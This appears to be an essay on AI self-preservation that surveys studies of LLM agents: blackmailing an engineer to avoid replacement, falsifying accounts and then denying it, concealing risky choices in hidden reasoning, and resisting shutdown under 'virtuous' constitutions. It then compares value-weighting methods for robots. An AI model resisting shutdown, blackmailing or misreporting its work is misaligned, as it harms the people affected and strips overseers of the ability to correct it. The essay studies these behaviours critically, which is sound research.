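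The hiker's excuse depends on a real emergency, no milder way out, and an owner who needs the property less. Alpha could meet these conditions when it takes Beta's surplus, if shutting down harms a program at all. GPT-4o's attacks don't meet them because the victim needed its energy just as much. Tapping the grid doesn't meet them either, because patients need the power more. Even Coca-Vila's rule for traffic emergencies requires bystanders to accept only minor harm. A program may also have a weaker claim than a hiker because its operator can often restart it from a saved copy.

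Another objection is that anyone can claim to be in need. In *Southwark v Williams* (1971), an English court refused to let homeless families use necessity to justify occupying empty houses, partly for this reason. Software agents already make false claims of this kind. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days in *Emergence World*. The agents need credits to recharge, and they die if their energy reaches zero. They can steal credits, though the towns' rules ban theft.

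In the town run entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, no agent stole and all ten survived. But in 18 verified cases, an agent pleaded for help by falsely claiming to have no credits left. A fair-shares principle can't work if agents lie about what they have, so an agent that claims to be in need should have to show its balance.

### Instinct, instruction or role

Masumori and Ikegami describe their results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but the trials are too few to support a strong conclusion. If calling the situation a game had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap as large as five attacks in six trials against one in six would appear by chance about 8% of the time. GPT-4o also showed the largest change among eight models, and the largest of eight changes is more likely to be a fluke than a change in one model chosen in advance.

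The two tests also give conflicting evidence of a single drive to survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of six trials but refused to cross the poison in four of six. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Such a drive should have made Haiku keep its energy and Gemini stay out of the poison.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its usual attacks reflect a real concern for survival. But killing in a game does no real harm, so calling the situation a game could just as easily have led to more attacks. GPT-4o may instead have been playing whatever part the prompt suggested. The default prompt describes dying, having offspring and killing others for their energy, and includes a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings", so a desperate fight fits the story. The researchers found similar behaviour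 when they removed the word "kill", but they kept the rest of the story.

The prompt in Mohammadi and Yavari's study explicitly makes survival the agent's primary goal. One agent reasoned, "This action is ethically questionable, but survival is my primary goal." It may have been following instructions. An agent's motive is similarly hard to identify when researchers tell a model that they will shut it down. But the prompt also forbade using the grid, and patients would lose power whatever the agent's motive.

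### Results from 2026 models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but newer ones are just as sensitive to wording. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents share a fishery. Each needs seven fish a round and starves if it gets fewer and its savings can't cover the shortfall. In the harshest version, the group needs 35 fish a round, but the lake can sustainably supply only 28. The agents write and vote on laws, including laws that expel a member.

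Rehm also held one such law fixed and changed only a short note on the ballot. These are the shares of agents that voted for their own removal under the harshest scarcity, with 80 ballots behind each figure:

| Note on the ballot | Voted for their own removal |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Agents have a duty to the community | 91% |
| Agents should act in their own interest | 2.5% |

The agents' choices also depended on their circumstances. With no note, only 4% accepted removal when fish were plentiful and leaving would have saved nobody. But a single sentence changed the result by nearly 90 percentage points, so neither 91% nor 2.5% measures a fixed tendency toward self-preservation in these models.

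Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, also found that agents' behaviour depended on the goal they were given. The agents were small open models that spent energy on thinking and earned more by answering questions correctly. Those told to maximise the group's energy gave some of their own away to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result. Agents rarely chose sabotage when it was available, even when told to maximise their own energy.

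High crime rates don't prove that agents are desperate for energy either. In a town that Akkil and colleagues populated with four different models, agents committed 237 crimes, but only 24 were thefts. The rest were punches and arson, which provide no credits. The prompt listed punching as a way to restore an agent's "influence", but it also described violence as criminal. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, so these counts aren't enough to rank the models.

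An agent can also pursue its own survival badly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told groups of four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) to keep their own electricity supply going. The copies shared a reserve that refilled fastest when half full. In the scarcest condition, they needed 11 units a round from it, but it could replace at most 9.17. They could have used less or contributed some of their daytime surplus. Instead, by rounds 5 to 7 of 24, all three models had drawn the average reserve below half full. The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. Taking less would have served both self-preservation and fair sharing.

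More supply can remove the conflict. When Rehm gave the fishing community a treasury of 100 units, proposals to expel members almost disappeared. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

When resources are scarce, procedural rules may protect agents better than appeals to the victim's suffering. In Rehm's ballots, a note that the expelled agent would die reduced votes to remove another agent by 10 percentage points. A note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced them by 28 points, with a drop in all eight models.

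## An AI model told that it will be shut down

The software agents in the energy simulations stopped when their power ran out, but a model can also stop because its operator decides to replace it. Suppose a language model that handles a company's email reads that an engineer will switch it off that afternoon and install a newer system. It can accept the decision, object openly, or act against the people responsible, for instance by threatening to reveal something the engineer wants to keep private.

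| Value system | Accept | Object openly | Blackmail the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarian | Best if the new system is better | Best if people have missed something | Almost never best |
| Justice | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Self-preservation | Unacceptable | Acceptable if it might work | Acceptable, and preferred if likelier to work |

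Like the robot on a borrowed processor, the model faces no moral dilemma, because nothing morally requires it to keep running. Self-defence doctrine doesn't help it either, because the law doesn't treat a company switching off its own software as an attack on anyone.

### The blackmail tests of June 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar scenario in its safety report on Claude 4, and Willison quotes the key passage in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

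In June 2025 Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models, including some from other companies. According to VentureBeat, leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict over goals. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the same top figure. Anthropic also found that either pressure alone could lead to blackmail.

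These rates show that many models would take a seriously harmful option when one was easily available. They don't measure how often a deployed model would blackmail someone, because the scenario supplies a secret, a deadline and one person with the power to stop the replacement, and real inboxes rarely contain all three.

Anthropic's explanation, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. It also considers whether that training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether other training had spilled over into it. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to use. When it could send emails by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from reading, probably including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related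 test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The figures below are averages across three tests, in which the model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Harmful choices |
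|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not taking the harmful option in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A smaller set of conversations advising users about the users' own ethical problems | About 1% |

The advice worked even though it did not resemble the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, and the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

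The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. The score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

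If their explanation is right, the 2025 models may have blackmailed the engineer because that is what an AI does in such a story, rather than because they had a settled aim to survive. The harm to the engineer would be the same either way, but the remedy is different. A developer who suspects a drive to survive would try to weaken it, while Anthropic mostly taught the model reasons for acting well.

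### Faking the accounts to avoid dismissal

A model can also protect its position without threatening anybody. In *Survive at All Costs* (March 2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues had language models prepare a company's annual accounts. The researchers told each model that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that perhaps nobody would fully monitor its work. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years. The researchers ran each model five times. The table shows how often each model reported a false profit.

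| Model | 2020 and 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The models also often overwrote the original data. When the researchers asked about this and pointed to the evidence, every model except GLM-4.5 denied doing it.

Falsifying the accounts breaks a rule against lying and is unfair to the people who rely on them, so again only self-preservation supports it. But the models had nothing to hide in the profitable years, so comparing good and bad years can't show whether they were responding to the threat of dismissal or generally tend to please the board with good news. Loss-making years without any threat would make a better comparison.

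Lu and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 short cases. Each offers a safe choice, which may lead to the model's shutdown, and a risky one, which protects the model but may harm society. In one case, an AI that allocates medical resources can secretly alter a competitor's test results. The researchers asked 20 models to write two thoughts for each case and make a choice in each thought. Users would see one thought, while the other would be hidden and guide the model's actions.

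| Model | Risky choice in visible thought | Risky choice in hidden thought | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models prone to risky choices often conceal them seems too strong. Asking a model for one thought for the public and another that nobody will see encourages it to make them different, and Qwen3-30B Thinking made the hidden one safer. When the researchers asked for a single choice instead, Llama 3.1 8B chose the risky option 4.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% in its hidden thoughts. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8.2% and 25.8%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts, and that their two-thought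 format can itself make answers malicious.

Wording mattered as much here as in the energy simulations. When the researchers added a few sentences telling the model that its mission came first and that it would be a "useless entity" after a shutdown, Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%.

### The same replacement seen from both sides

It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model is protecting itself, because sometimes the old system is the better choice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore ask the model the same question twice, first as the system in use, which faces replacement, and then as the proposed replacement. Each system's test scores stay the same both times.

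Suppose the system in use averages 80 points and its proposed replacement averages 82. A model might reasonably decide either way on whether two points are worth the trouble of switching. But it can't reasonably reject the switch when it is given the role of the old system and recommend it when given the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model does this.

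The researchers created 1,000 such cases, in which the newcomer was better by up to five points, and tested 23 models. Thirteen had a self-preservation rate above 40%. The rate was 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random answering probably doesn't explain the rates in the twenties. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own side in both roles 25% of the time, which Migliarini and colleagues found was extremely rare.

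The models also judged the case as outsiders. Their answers as the newcomer mostly matched their answers as outsiders, but the most biased models answered differently when they played the old system. So the bias came mainly from resisting replacement rather than overselling the newcomer. It was strongest when the two systems were closely matched. Models playing the old system raised switching costs and risks that the case had not mentioned, then dismissed the same concerns when they played the newcomer.

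Telling a model to accept replacement helped, but not always enough. For one version of Qwen3-30B, the self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. In another test, where the old system was more likely than its replacement to produce malicious or vulnerable code, the same model still had a rate of 78.4%.

A model that rarely resists replacement may still have poor judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. A model that always agrees is consistent, but its advice can't help a company choose between two systems.

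Another weakness of the test is that a model may treat "you are the system in use" as a request to argue for that system, as a lawyer argues for a client. Recommending oneself in a report is also much milder than blackmail. Even so, a company that asks a model whether to replace it should get a second opinion from a system that isn't one of the options.

### When the shutdown looks unjust

So far, the harmful option has been wrong under every moral system. The choice is harder if the model has reason to think its shutdown will hurt someone.

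Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for bad reactions to medicines, and the model finds signs that a new drug is damaging some patients' kidneys. The manager who bought the drug then orders the hospital to switch the model off tonight, and the model concludes that he wants to hide the problem. Justice gives the model a reason to oppose the shutdown, because the patients have a claim to protection. Self-preservation gives it another reason, so a message such as "You must not switch me off, because patients will suffer" could come from either motive.

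An option that protects the patients but not the model separates the two:

| Value system | Stop without reporting | Report to the safety officer, then stop | Threaten the manager to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Forbidden if the model has a duty to report | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarian | Unacceptable | Usually best | Best only if nothing else works and the model is right |
| Justice | Unacceptable | Required | Wrongs the manager when a report would do |
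| Self-preservation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

A model that cares about the patients should be satisfied once the safety officer has the findings. If it keeps looking for ways to stay switched on, the patients were probably not its only concern. Researchers could also reverse the case, so that the model's own errors are hurting patients, and see whether it recommends its shutdown just as firmly. Or they could use the two-role method and ask it about another model in the same position.

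If the safety officer can't be reached and patients will receive the drug tonight, the rule against threats really does conflict with the duty to protect the patients. Many people would say that saving lives overrides the rule, as it overrides the debt in Plato's example. If neither the rule nor the duty overrides the other, the model is in a moral dilemma.

But the argument for a threat depends on the model being right about the manager, and its judgment is least reliable when its own replacement is at stake. Suppose a successful threat would save ten patients if the model is right, but would keep a faulty model running and harm five if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the model is right, the threat does more good than harm on average when 10p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above one third. A model that is 50% confident would therefore make the threat. But if bias has doubled its confidence,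 the true probability is 25%, and the threat does more harm than good on average.

A successful threat keeps the model running whether it is right or wrong. Open objection is safer because somebody may check the model's evidence, then stop the drug if the model is right or switch the model off if it is wrong.

### Whether a virtuous model would resist

Good character may not be a safe substitute for a strict rule in such cases. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) argue in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* that it would make a very capable model dangerous. They draw from Aristotle the view that a rational agent flourishes by choosing its own projects, respecting itself and resisting arbitrary interference, and they argue that these traits would lead a powerful AI to resist human control.

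To test this, they trained models on different constitutions, written sets of principles for how a model should behave. The virtuous constitution includes truthfulness, justice and independent judgment. The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" and has the model let humans decide its ultimate goals. A third group learned only to be helpful, with no constitution.

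In one test, each model read emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it, change its goals or require approval for its actions. In another, managers ordered the model to approve something that the company's expert considered illegal or unsafe. The table gives the results for two base models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

| Behaviour | Base model | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
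|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted against its own replacement | Qwen | 50.6% | 57.3% | 32.7% |
| Acted against its own replacement | Mistral | 34.0% | 23.5% | 10.0% |
| Acted against any of five kinds of decision | Qwen | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Acted against any of five kinds of decision | Mistral | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Approved the harmful act | Qwen | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| Approved the harmful act | Mistral | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

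The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate ones, but that doesn't show that virtue made them resist. Across all five kinds of decision, both virtuous models resisted less than the models with no constitution. Only the virtuous Qwen model resisted its replacement more than its helpful-only counterpart did.

The score also counts a polite email asking the company to reconsider as "acting against" the decision, the same as blackmail. We wouldn't call an employee dangerous for arguing against her own dismissal, so the score can't show how many of these models were a threat to anyone.

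Other results support Del Pinal and colleagues better. When a person pressed the Qwen models over several messages to give up some power or resource, the virtuous model resisted most, scoring 5.95 out of 10, against 4.83 for the helpful-only model and 3.85 for the subordinate one. Virtuous training also raised a small Mistral model's endorsement of statements that the researchers class as risky from 32.3% to 52.9%, though some of those statements are as mild as a wish to be more creative.

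Some of the "virtuous" models also did things that no virtuous agent would do. In an example that Del Pinal and colleagues print in full, one model anonymously threatens to expose an executive's affair. Its constitution forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, though the instructions for that run told it to put business results ahead of ethics. The example shows that the training didn't reliably produce virtue, and it is weak evidence of what a virtuous agent would do.

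There is also the philosophical objection that virtue includes justice and prudence as well as self-respect, and a good official can argue against her removal, lose the argument and leave. Del Pinal and colleagues would probably answer that an agent who accepts unjustified interference has the traits of a subordinate. But refusing to do harm is separate from resisting removal, and a model could refuse to approve an unsafe drug and still let the company switch it off. None of their constitutions clearly combines refusing to do harm with accepting shutdown, so the experiments don't test the most attractive option.

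The strongest finding is that the subordinate Qwen model approved the harmful act in 63.0% of runs, more than three times as often as the helpful-only model. Making a model easy for its developer to control also makes it easier for the wrong person to control.

### Whether a machine's survival has moral weight

All of the above is based on the assumption that the model loses nothing of moral importance when the company switches it off. If that assumption is wrong, the company may owe the model something.

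*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies that differ on what machines could be. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson think that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and they would blame designers for a machine's bad behaviour. Alejandro Rosas expects an AI with human-level intelligence to have the status of a person. He would still deny it the freedom to set morality aside for self-interested reasons, so even a machine that is a person would not be free to use blackmail to avoid being replaced.

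Erica Neely, another co-author, thinks it prudent to consider such questions before the technology arrives. In earlier work she argued that a machine able to form desires about its own future has interests, and therefore moral standing. A right to self-defence would follow naturally, but presumably with the same limits as a person's. A model that can still object has a milder option, and replacing it for ordinary business reasons may not be wrongful at all.

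It is also unclear what would have to survive for a model to preserve itself. Switching a model off may mean ending one conversation, withdrawing the model from every customer, or deleting its weights, the stored numbers that make it work. Only deleting the weights is permanent. Models' answers don't resolve this question. In Migliarini and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B resisted replacement less when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one.

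Del Pinal and colleagues cite Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad among the philosophers who see a tension between keeping AI safe and treating it well. In the tests above, for example, researchers read a model's private notes, give it false reports of its own shutdown, and retrain it if they dislike what it does. These precautions are sensible with a program, but doing the same to a person would be seriously wrong. Training a model not to mind its own shutdown would remove the conflict, but if the model had interests, this might be like raising a servant to be content with servitude.

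Another argument for giving AI systems rights doesn't depend on their moral standing. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that rights such as owning property and making contracts could give AIs a reason to cooperate with people. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose a model values staying in service at 1 and deletion at 0, and blackmail has a 30% chance of keeping it in service. If cooperating leads to deletion, blackmail has an expected value of 0.3 and cooperation has a value of 0. If the company promises to store the weights of models that cooperate, and the model values storage at 0.5, cooperation becomes the better choice.

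Promising a model better terms works only if the model has stable preferences and believes the promise. A model that blackmails people because the situation resembles a science-fiction plot would not respond to better terms. Rights that protect a well-behaved model could also make a dangerous one harder to stop.

Others would give people priority as long as the moral standing of machines is uncertain. We know that the engineer and the hospital's patients can suffer, and we don't know whether the model can. That difference justifies a shutdown if it protects people from a real danger. But even a small chance of harming the model is a reason to take simple precautions. Storing a model's weights costs little and makes a mistaken shutdown reversible. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

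### What developers tell their models to do

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution does not, however, leave shutdown to the model's judgment. Claude may disagree through legitimate channels but may not undermine the ability of those responsible for it to correct, retrain or switch it off. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test this combination of good character and non-resistance.

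*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the constitution's more specific rules. Claude must not secretly sabotage its assigned work or try to deceive or manipulate the people it works for. It should also behave the same way "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The last rule matters for all the shutdown tests, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested would pass them and still be dangerous. Lynch and colleagues add that Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

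The 2025 version of OpenAI's code, the Model Spec, barred models from pursuing self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as goals of their own, and from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. In the hospital case, these two rules together forbid a threat whether the model's motive is survival or justice, so nobody has to determine the motive. The model could still report the kidney damage, because its job is to find and report bad reactions.

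Anthropic's reason for its rule is that training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. This argument holds even if the model's survival has value. A model's sincere belief that its shutdown is unjust doesn't answer the argument, because a badly trained model could be just as sincere. Under the rule, some model will eventually be right about the drug, fail to convince anyone and let the hospital switch it off. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that the rule applies even where resisting would be right, and accepts this.

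## Ways to settle on one action when several are defensible

A developer that forbids its models to resist shutdown has settled one conflict in advance by ranking human control above the models' other principles. Ranking is only one way to settle such conflicts, and a robot may act differently under another method even if its values stay the same.

Suppose a guard robot in a warehouse finds a man attacking Amara, who works there at night. He is delirious with fever and doesn't know what he is doing. The robot can use force against him, shield her with its body or leave. Its designers score each option from 0 to 10 under three value systems and give each system a weight:

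| Value system | Weight | Force | Shield | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence doctrine | 0.40 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Justice | 0.35 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Self-preservation | 0.25 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 5.15 | 6.00 | 4.70 |

These figures are invented. Force would stop the man most reliably, but it scores badly under justice because he isn't to blame for the attack. Leaving scores slightly better under justice, but only because Amara's colleagues are already on their way. Self-defence doctrine mostly permits acts rather than grading them, so the scores in its row are the designers' own interpretation.

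### Adding up the scores

To get a weighted total, the robot multiplies each system's score by that system's weight and adds the results. Force gets (0.40 × 9) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 2) = 5.15. Shielding has the highest total, so the robot shields Amara.

With this method, every value counts in every decision, and a compromise such as shielding can win because it never scores badly, even though it never scores above 6. Self-driving cars usually choose their path in a similar way. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that their planners combine aims such as safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single number. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct.

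Values may also interact in ways that a sum can't reflect. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) takes this objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The man's innocence counts heavily against force if shielding would also work, but much less if only force can save Amara, and a fixed weight of 0.35 is the same in both cases.

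### When the scores have no common scale

Now suppose another engineer triples all the self-preservation scores, so that leaving gets 30 instead of 10.

| Weighted total | Force | Shield | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.15 | 6.00 | 4.70 |
| Self-preservation scores tripled | 6.15 | 9.00 | 9.70 |

The robot now abandons Amara, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Any multiplier above 2.3 has the same result.

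The designers could score everything from 0 to 10, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable. A 10 for self-preservation means the robot escapes undamaged, while a 9 for self-defence means Amara gets very good protection. Neither value system includes a rate for trading damage to the robot against injuries to a person, so choosing the scale also sets the weights. Tripling the self-preservation scores has the same effect as tripling the weight of self-preservation, which would raise it from a quarter of the total to half.

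Philosophers call values incommensurable when they can't be measured in a common unit. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that we can often compare such values anyway. A lifetime achievement clearly contributes more to someone's life than a slice of apple pie does, even though we have no unit for measuring both contributions. Similarly, we can see that Amara's life matters more than a dent in the robot without the common unit that a weighted total would require.

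A common repair is to rescale each system's scores so that its worst available option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Tripling a system's scores then makes no difference. The totals become 0.40 for force, 0.70 for shielding and 0.37 for leaving, so the robot still shields Amara, and force comes second. But if the robot has lost its padding and can't shield anyone, the two remaining options score 0 and 1 under each system. Force still totals 0.40, but leaving now totals 0.60, so the robot drives away, although it ranked force above leaving when it could also shield her. Losing the padding gives it no reason to rank those two options differently. Equalising the standard deviation of each system's scores, instead of their range, leads to the same reversal here.

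Rescaling also removes information about how much is at stake. Even if the robot risked only a scratch, its self-preservation scores would still run from 0 to 1.

A better repair is to ask people about concrete trades, such as how much damage to the robot they would accept to spare Amara a broken arm. This openly treats the multiplier as a moral judgment, so people will disagree about it. But the designers may not need an exact figure. Shielding wins for any multiplier between 0.15 and 2.3, so they only have to agree that the right one is in that range. Somebody who thinks a machine's survival hardly matters would choose a multiplier below 0.15, and then force narrowly wins.

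### Rankings, vetoes and layers

Under strict ranking, the designers put the value systems in order, and the robot takes the option that does best under the top one, using the others only to break ties. It uses force if self-defence doctrine comes first, shields Amara if justice does, and leaves if self-preservation does. This method needs no exchange rate between the systems' scores, so tripling one system's scores doesn't change the robot's choice. People can also easily predict what the robot will do.

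The drawback is that lower-ranked systems hardly ever affect the decision. If self-defence doctrine came first and gave shielding 8.9 instead of 6, the robot would still use force because it scored a tenth of a point higher, however badly it hurt the man. Townsend and colleagues raise a similar problem with ranking the prevention of harm above respect for a person's choices, since the harm might be trivial and the interference serious.

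A ranking also needs a justification. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, looks for one in Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. In a scenario based on Aesop's ant and grasshopper, agents can work or play in summer, but those that play have no food in winter. Preferring a long life to a pleasant one may be a matter of taste, since Achilles chose glory and an early death, but food is a more basic need than solitary play, so the agents ought to work.

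Maslow's hierarchy covers human needs, so it doesn't include the guard robot's own survival. That counts against leaving, since only the robot would be better off if it left than if it shielded Amara. But Amara and the man both need safety, so the hierarchy doesn't decide between shielding her and using force on him.

A veto is less drastic than a full ranking. The robot rejects every option that falls below a minimum score, then takes the highest weighted total among the rest. The dutiful rescue agent's conditions worked roughly like this. With a minimum of 3 under self-defence doctrine and justice, the robot rejects leaving and chooses shielding over force. Tripling the self-preservation scores no longer makes it leave, because no benefit to itself can make up for failing Amara so badly.

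The result depends heavily on the minimum score. A minimum of 4 also rules out force. A minimum of 7 rules out every option, because none scores above 6 under justice, and the designers have then created a prohibition dilemma by setting the minimum too high. If the best option has a score near the minimum, a tiny error in that score can also rule it out.

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) combines ranking with weights. In the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), designers sort values into layers called strata. A higher stratum always takes priority over a lower one, and weights apply only within a stratum. By default, an action scores 1 for each value it promotes, −1 for each value it goes against and 0 for the rest, though designers can use finer scores.

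Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who urgently needs insulin and could take it without asking from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. A selfish Hal puts only his own life in the top stratum and takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there. Taking the insulin promotes his life and endangers hers, and leaving it does the reverse, so each option adds up to 0. Property is in the next stratum and breaks the tie, so he leaves the insulin.

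If all three of the guard robot's value systems are in one stratum, MARS gives the ordinary weighted totals, and shielding wins. If the designers move self-preservation to a lower stratum, the totals in the top one are 4.65 for force, 4.50 for shielding and 2.20 for leaving, so the robot uses force. Ranking its own survival last makes the robot more violent here, because shielding had won partly on the points it got for keeping the robot fairly safe. Designers who expect a robot to be less violent when it puts its own survival last should check cases like this.

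Badea considers the method's flexibility a strength and reports that, with suitable settings, MARS reproduced the results of several earlier systems. This flexibility makes it useful for comparing moral views. But if designers can tune a system to give almost any answer, its answer is not evidence that they chose the right settings.

### Giving up as few values as possible

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) check whether a plan satisfies each value instead of scoring the plan. If no plan satisfies all of a robot's values, the robot faces a moral conflict and has to set some values aside.

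Suppose the guard robot has three such values: protect Amara, don't injure the man, and stay undamaged.

| Plan | Protect Amara | Don't injure the man | Stay undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Yes | No | No |
| Shield | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leave | No | Yes | Yes |

Shielding satisfies every value that force does and one more, so even people who weigh the values differently should rule out force. Shielding and leaving each give up one value, so the method leaves them tied.

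Counting values can't settle such a tie sensibly. Grandi and colleagues imagine a robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open. Each choice breaks one rule, so the two are equal by count. The count also depends on how the designers word the list. If they replace "stay undamaged" with "keep the arms intact" and "keep the sensors intact", the option of leaving satisfies three values and the option of shielding satisfies only two.

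Grandi and colleagues therefore rank the values in groups and consider a lower group only when the higher ones don't decide. They illustrate this with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which delays it, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Safety comes first, and not annoying people comes next. The designers can place the goal of arriving on time at different levels:

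| Priority of arriving on time | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below not annoying people | Ask | Ask |
| Above not annoying people, below safety | Horn | Ask |

For urgent deliveries, hospital staff could raise the goal to the middle level. Grandi and colleagues advise designers never to let it rank above safety.

Their method also makes decisions easy to explain, because one value or group of values always determines the choice between two plans. Comparing two given plans takes little computing time, but finding out whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. As Grandi and colleagues acknowledge, the method also works less well for values that a plan can partly satisfy. In the table above, for example, a dent and total destruction count the same.

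### Letting arguments defeat one another

In 2002 Bench-Capon introduced value-based argumentation, in which a program compares arguments for actions instead of scoring the actions. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) sets out the rules. Each argument rests on a value, and an argument defeats any argument it attacks unless the one under attack rests on a more important value. An argument is acceptable if the arguments on its side defeat every argument that defeats it.

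The guard robot has an argument for force based on self-defence, one for shielding based on justice and one for leaving based on self-preservation. Each conflicts with the other two, since the robot can do only one thing. The argument with the highest-ranked value wins, so the method gives the same results as strict ranking. All three arguments are subjectively acceptable because each wins under at least one ranking, but none is objectively acceptable because none wins under every ranking.

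The method is more useful when new facts come in. Suppose a colleague has already pulled Amara to safety. If everyone agrees that facts outrank values, this fact defeats the arguments for force and shielding, however the values are ranked. The argument for leaving becomes objectively acceptable, and nobody has to settle how much a robot's survival matters. Designers can use the method to find which decisions depend on a disputed ranking.

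It gives no answer when two opposing arguments rest on the same value. If one argument appeals to Amara's safety and the other to the man's, each defeats the other. Sophie's case is similar, because the same rule required her to save each of her children.

Ranking the values raises the same question as before. Bench-Capon notes that in these models preferences between values are subjective, even if the values themselves are objective.

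### Treating the value systems as rival theories

So far, the designers have assumed that all three value systems matter, but they might instead be unsure which one is right. The weights would then be the probabilities they assign to each system, with 40% for self-defence doctrine, 35% for justice and 25% for self-preservation. The 25% makes sense only as the probability that the robot's survival has serious moral value.

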